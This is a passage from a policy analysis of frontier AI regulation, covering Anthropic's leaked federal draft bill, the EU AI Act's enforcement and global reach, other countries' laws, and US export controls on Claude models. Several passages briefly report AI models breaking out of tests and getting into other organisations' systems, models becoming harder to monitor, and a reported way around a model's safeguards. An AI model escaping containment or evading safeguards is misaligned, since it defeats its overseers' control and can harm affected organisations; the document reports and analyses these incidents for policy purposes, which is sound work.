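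The draft would preempt state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would leave state child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. States could not go further than the federal rules in the preempted areas, and only Congress could make those rules stricter, so they would be hard to tighten.

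Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other areas. Hashim credited it with good rules on companies' security, and provisions for models that escape containment and for AI systems that automate AI research. He still thought it read as though the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

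Cimino said that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise the wording so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether companies can shut down their models. He pointed out that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it constrained regulation by the states or the federal government. He agreed it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. He wanted a court to act quickly on blocking in an emergency while guarding against abuse of the power.

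Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. Suppose a hearing takes ten days, blocking a harmless model for that long costs $500 million, and leaving a dangerous one in use causes $20 billion of damage. Blocking first is then better on average if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2.4 percent. Waiting for the court makes sense only if false alarms are very common or officials are likely to abuse the power.

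Anthropic had reason to fear abuse by the government. The Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Mowshowitz writes that the government had already taken down one of the company's models, Claude Fable 5, by improvised means. LawAI criticises this kind of federal response because it rests on legally questionable powers and gives the company no due process. A law with a clear procedure would protect developers as well as the public, but Anthropic's draft gave developers more of that protection.

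Amodei's post in December conceded more than Cimino had. He wrote that the preemption wording was too broad, that the company should not have presented the text as something like a complete bill, and that he had not read it. He said congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's framework in legislative form, and that the draft was only one part of what the company wanted. He still defended the role of the courts. In his experience, an agency that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter than one that can block models at will, which has no need to follow a rigorous procedure and may approve too much. He offers no examples, and an agency that expects to lose in court may also stop trying to block models.

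The table compares the leaked draft with OpenAI's blueprint and with the principles that Amodei published at the end of November, which Parekh summarises.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | A federal centre before release, and certified assessors periodically | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed testers, with evaluators inside the companies |
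| Can the government stop a model? | No, it can only recommend safeguards | Yes, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, including during training, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier safety | Congress preempts them | Congress preempts several kinds | Mostly remain, and states can go further |

### Does the leader still ask for the strictest law?

In October, when the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, Anthropic circulated a draft federal law with weaker rules than the Act's on who could evaluate a model. Amodei had not read the draft, so it is poor evidence of his own views. It is better evidence of what the company was prepared to accept, because its staff wrote it, gave it to legislators and defended it when it leaked.

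By the end of November Amodei was asking for much more than any American law requires. Parekh observes that a government that could stop a training run without an imminent threat would have something close to a licensing system. But the proposal commits Anthropic to little until the company supports a specific bill that includes this power. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas have been received coolly outside the company, so Anthropic may not have to decide soon whether to support such a bill.

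The Massachusetts bill is a better test, because Anthropic took the stricter side on a specific text against its largest competitors. The record suggests that Anthropic asks for more than its rivals in the states but was willing to give up some of it in Congress, perhaps because it judged that only a compromise could pass there. Amodei defends his whole record on those grounds, and critics who thought SB 1047 could become law have so far been wrong about what governors will sign. But Hashim argues that a summer of incidents and warnings from AI company employees had made stronger laws possible by October. If so, Anthropic was still bargaining on the basis of what could have passed in the spring.

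### Congress in December 2026

By early December Congress had not passed a federal frontier safety law. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress, and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Any bill will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

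A federal floor would suit many Democrats, while the administration has wanted a ceiling since 2025. To become law, a bill will probably have to give each side part of what it wants, for example by setting a demanding federal standard that displaces only state rules on the same subjects. If the two sides cannot agree, the existing state laws stay in force and other states can still pass stricter ones.

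Companies that dislike a proposed rule usually benefit when Congress does nothing. But on AI, a deadlock in Congress lets states keep passing stricter laws, so those who want to stop them need a federal law more than safety advocates do. Safety advocates can therefore refuse a weak deal, provided that the courts uphold the state laws and at least a few legislatures are still willing to go further than Illinois.

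## Whether frontier AI rules spread to other countries

The largest American AI developers already have to follow the EU's AI Act, while Congress is still arguing over a federal law. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. It will make AI safer elsewhere only if companies apply its rules worldwide or other governments copy them. Some of the rules meet Bradford's conditions for spreading much better than others do.

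### Could a developer leave?

Companies seldom publish AI revenue by jurisdiction, so the size of each economy is a rough substitute. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, and California a little under 4 percent.

Suppose a developer has revenue of €20 billion a year, 15 percent of it from the EU, and keeps half of its EU revenue after paying for the computing used to serve customers there. Selling in the EU is then worth €1.5 billion a year. The Act's largest fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €600 million. Even if the developer paid that fine every year, it would lose money by staying only if compliance cost more than another €900 million a year.

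California's market is worth about a quarter as much, but the state also has leverage over developers because several are based there. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is less than an hour away. A company could move its headquarters to Texas, but it would still have customers in California and might lose researchers who did not want to move.

### Who signed the Code, and what the EU can enforce

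The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, examine models, impose fines and order developers to reduce risks. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). California's SB 53 gives the state no power to order a recall.

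Most leading Western developers have signed the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief complained of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). No Chinese developer is on the list.

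Companies that refuse to sign the Code must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Unlike Responsible Care, the Code is backed by a regulator that can question a signatory's claims.

The AI Office has started asking such questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and to Anthropic about a model that had got into three other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must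 remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report). In November it asked how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These were only questions, so it is too early to tell whether the EU will use its stronger powers.

Staffing may limit how far it goes. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, with 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

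### What can differ from one country to another

Developers train a frontier model once and sell it everywhere. A separate European model would mean paying for much of the training again, so a rule that changes the training will usually change the model for everyone. Testing is just as hard to separate by country. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the result holds in every country where the company offers that model. Security is also hard to separate, because a thief who copies the weights from a data centre in Virginia gets the same model that Europeans use.

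Release dates and features are much easier to vary, and companies have often launched AI products later in Europe or left them out.

| Product | Outside the EU | In the EU | Area of law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | About 180 countries and territories by May 2023 | July 2023, after questions from the Irish regulator | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | United States from 2023 | March 2025, at first with fewer features | Data protection |
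| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition in digital markets |

These delays came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the Act's frontier rules did not cause them directly. But they show that a developer unhappy with a European rule can delay a launch in Europe, which is cheaper than leaving. If the company in the example launched a new model there two months late, it would risk at most two months of European profit, or €250 million. It would probably lose much less, because most customers would keep using the previous model. People elsewhere would get the new model on time and unchanged, so the European rule would not have spread.

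Filters could also differ by country, since a company can usually tell roughly where a request comes from. Suppose a developer spends €10 billion a year on computing for its customers, and a filter for weapons questions adds 1 percent, about what Anthropic reports for the newest version of its filter. Switching the filter off outside the EU would save €85 million, which is small for a company that might face lawsuits or a national ban if someone used its model in an attack. The main reason to keep the filter running worldwide is therefore to avoid those risks, rather than to comply with European law.

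### Rules about training and internal use

Most duties that are hard to divide between markets are process standards, which trade did little to spread among American states. The EU can partly avoid this problem by making good process a condition of sale, for example by requiring test records for a model to stay on the market.

The EU's power to block sales gives it leverage only over models that a company wants to sell there. A developer might keep its most capable model inside the company, for example to speed up its own research. California is better placed to regulate such models because developers often do this work in the state.

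The break-ins have made this limit a practical issue. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Constantin notes that lawyers told reporters the exemption puts such testing out of the EU's reach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

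The lawyers' reading is open to dispute. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the strictest rules, so this duty can apply well before release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life also begins with its main training run. And the exemption would matter less if a model involved in a break-in was already on sale. Still, until a court decides, companies have some reason to think the EU can ask them about an accident in testing but cannot punish them for it.

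The Act also gives American companies little reason to seek a similar law at home. Strict European limits helped German carmakers because some of their rivals lacked the technology to meet them, but nearly all the leading American AI developers already sell in Europe. If Congress copied a European testing duty, the duty would mostly fall on companies that already have to meet it, and Chinese competitors could still ignore it outside the American market. American companies might oppose such a law less because they have already paid to comply, but this would help the law less than a company lobbying for it to raise its rivals' costs.

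### Two forecasts from 2022

In August 2022, while European legislators were still negotiating the Act, Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that parts of it were likely to spread abroad both de facto and de jure. They expected the strongest de facto spread for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They also thought that developers of general-purpose models might follow EU rules worldwide so that customers could build compliant products on those models.

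In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings the same year, Alex Engler expected a more limited effect. He agreed that manufacturers would often follow the rules everywhere for AI built into products such as machinery, but he thought foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards. He expected the Act to change international platforms such as LinkedIn as a whole, because their algorithms learn from users in many countries. But a company that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the Act only for its European clients.

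The forecasts also differed on notices telling people they are talking to an AI. Engler expected most websites worldwide to show them, since adding one is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that companies would use them outside Europe.

So far Engler's prediction about notices looks better. The EU's requirement took effect in August 2026, and a data protection specialist said in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) that month that the notices had already spread. Anthropic has also announced that it will put a hidden watermark in text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. If the company builds the watermark into the models themselves, users outside the EU will get it too.

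The main forecasts about high-risk systems remain untested because the EU postponed those rules. The AI Omnibus, a law from the same package as the proposed GDPR changes, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. It moved most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the frontier rules, and it gave the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

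*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes research finding that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. But a company can cite a law in a report without changing its products. The GDPR study measured the behavior of websites outside that law's reach and found only small changes.

Siegmann and Anderljung were too optimistic about de jure spread, at least in the first few years. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that the Act has inspired few other countries. Its main example is Peru, and it names Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, though Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Vietnam did pass a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU, but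 neither country has copied the Act.

Both forecasts focused on high-risk systems because the Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, though Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add some. They also suggested that Californian AI rules might influence federal law, which OpenAI now proposes.

### Have other countries passed frontier laws?

South Korea has come closest to adopting comparable frontier AI rules. Its AI Basic Act has rules for "high-impact" systems and a separate provision for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the number California uses. The table compares South Korea with three other countries.

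| Country | Main law or policy | Duties for the most capable models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the government | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period of at least a year |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of May 2025 | None specific to them; companies must cooperate with government policy | The government can investigate and give advice, but the Act sets no fines |
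| United Kingdom | No general AI law as of early 2026 | None in law; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | None specific to frontier AI |
| China | Rules for public generative AI services since 2023, and for labelling AI content since 2025 | None specific to them; many public services need a security assessment before launch | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |

The Korean provision shows little sign of coming from a company's framework. It does not require developers to publish one or to set capability thresholds. Its computing threshold had already appeared in government policy, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies could still have influenced the provision. The Korean internet company Naver published a safety framework in June 2024, six months before the legislature passed the Act, and both Naver and Samsung had signed the Seoul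 commitments. But the Act's general duties to assess and reduce risk could have come from almost any modern safety law.

Korea's law also has little force of its own because its penalties are small. A fine of $20,000 is one fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. Most large developers will comply anyway, because the work overlaps with what they already do for California and the EU. The Korean law therefore gives another government the results of that work without getting any company to do much more.

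Japan chose to encourage companies rather than compel them. British governments did more than most to spread safety frameworks, but without legislation. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and it co-hosted the Seoul summit the following May. The Labour Party then promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the start of 2026, after a year and a half in office, it had not introduced a bill. Voluntary testing may have made a law seem less urgent, although ministers also wanted to attract AI investment.

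China's binding rules have a different purpose. The security assessments deal largely with what a chatbot may say, including political content, and the 2023 rules exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public in mainland China. In July 2025, however, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary safety framework with warning levels for dangerous capabilities, much like those of American companies. In these four countries, company frameworks have inspired other frameworks more clearly than they have inspired law.

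### Models that anyone can download

Even a strict law in every large Western market would miss some models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change a copy. Users can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training, and a filter on the developer's servers does not apply to copies run elsewhere.

The AI Act covers these models, because a developer that offers its model for free download in the EU has put it on the market, and the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to the most capable ones. But the Act is hard to enforce against a Chinese company with no offices or revenue in Europe, because the EU would have little to seize if the company refused to pay a fine. The Commission could have websites take the model down, but that would not remove the copies people already have. Meta's licence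 prohibited Europeans from using its image-reading models, but a downloaded copy works wherever the user lives.

The most capable open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They trail the best closed models by months, which limits what any rule on the closed ones can achieve. Suppose a closed model learns to find serious flaws in software, and an open one can do the same eight months later. A law that makes the closed model's developer restrict access gives everyone else eight months to fix those flaws, which could be very valuable against hacking. The delay helps less against biological weapons, since a country cannot develop and stockpile vaccines for every possible threat in that time.

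As in Kennard's model, a leading company also has less reason to want a strict law when some of its competitors are outside the law's reach. If the company sells access to a closed model, a strict law may lead some of its customers to switch to a free model that the law doesn't cover.

### When governments divide the market

Governments may tighten their own rules to help their exporters, as with cars. The United States has instead pressed the EU to be more lenient with American technology companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. His administration had also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. If the EU expects tariffs in response to a large fine, it may hesitate to impose one, and the Act's maximum penalty will then overstate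 the real risk to a developer.

Governments can also decide which countries get a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

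The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. This was an extreme case of non-divisibility, since a restriction meant for foreigners also cut off Americans. The department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June and withdrew the order on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that by then Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

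Companies may find the next such order easier to carry out. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider internal controls based on users' nationality. Once a company has built a system that sorts users by nationality, it can offer different models or safeguards to different countries at little extra cost. Export controls could therefore weaken de facto spread even after a government lifts them.

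They also weaken the EU's bargaining position. A regulator gains no leverage by threatening to shut a model out of its market if the developer's home government has already kept the model at home. The EU had spent months before June seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Commission is now seeking an international agreement instead of relying on its market alone. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the Commission renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won Congress in November, working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be control over access to advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. So far the United States has used this control mainly to slow China's progress,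 and has not offered China access in exchange for following common safety rules.
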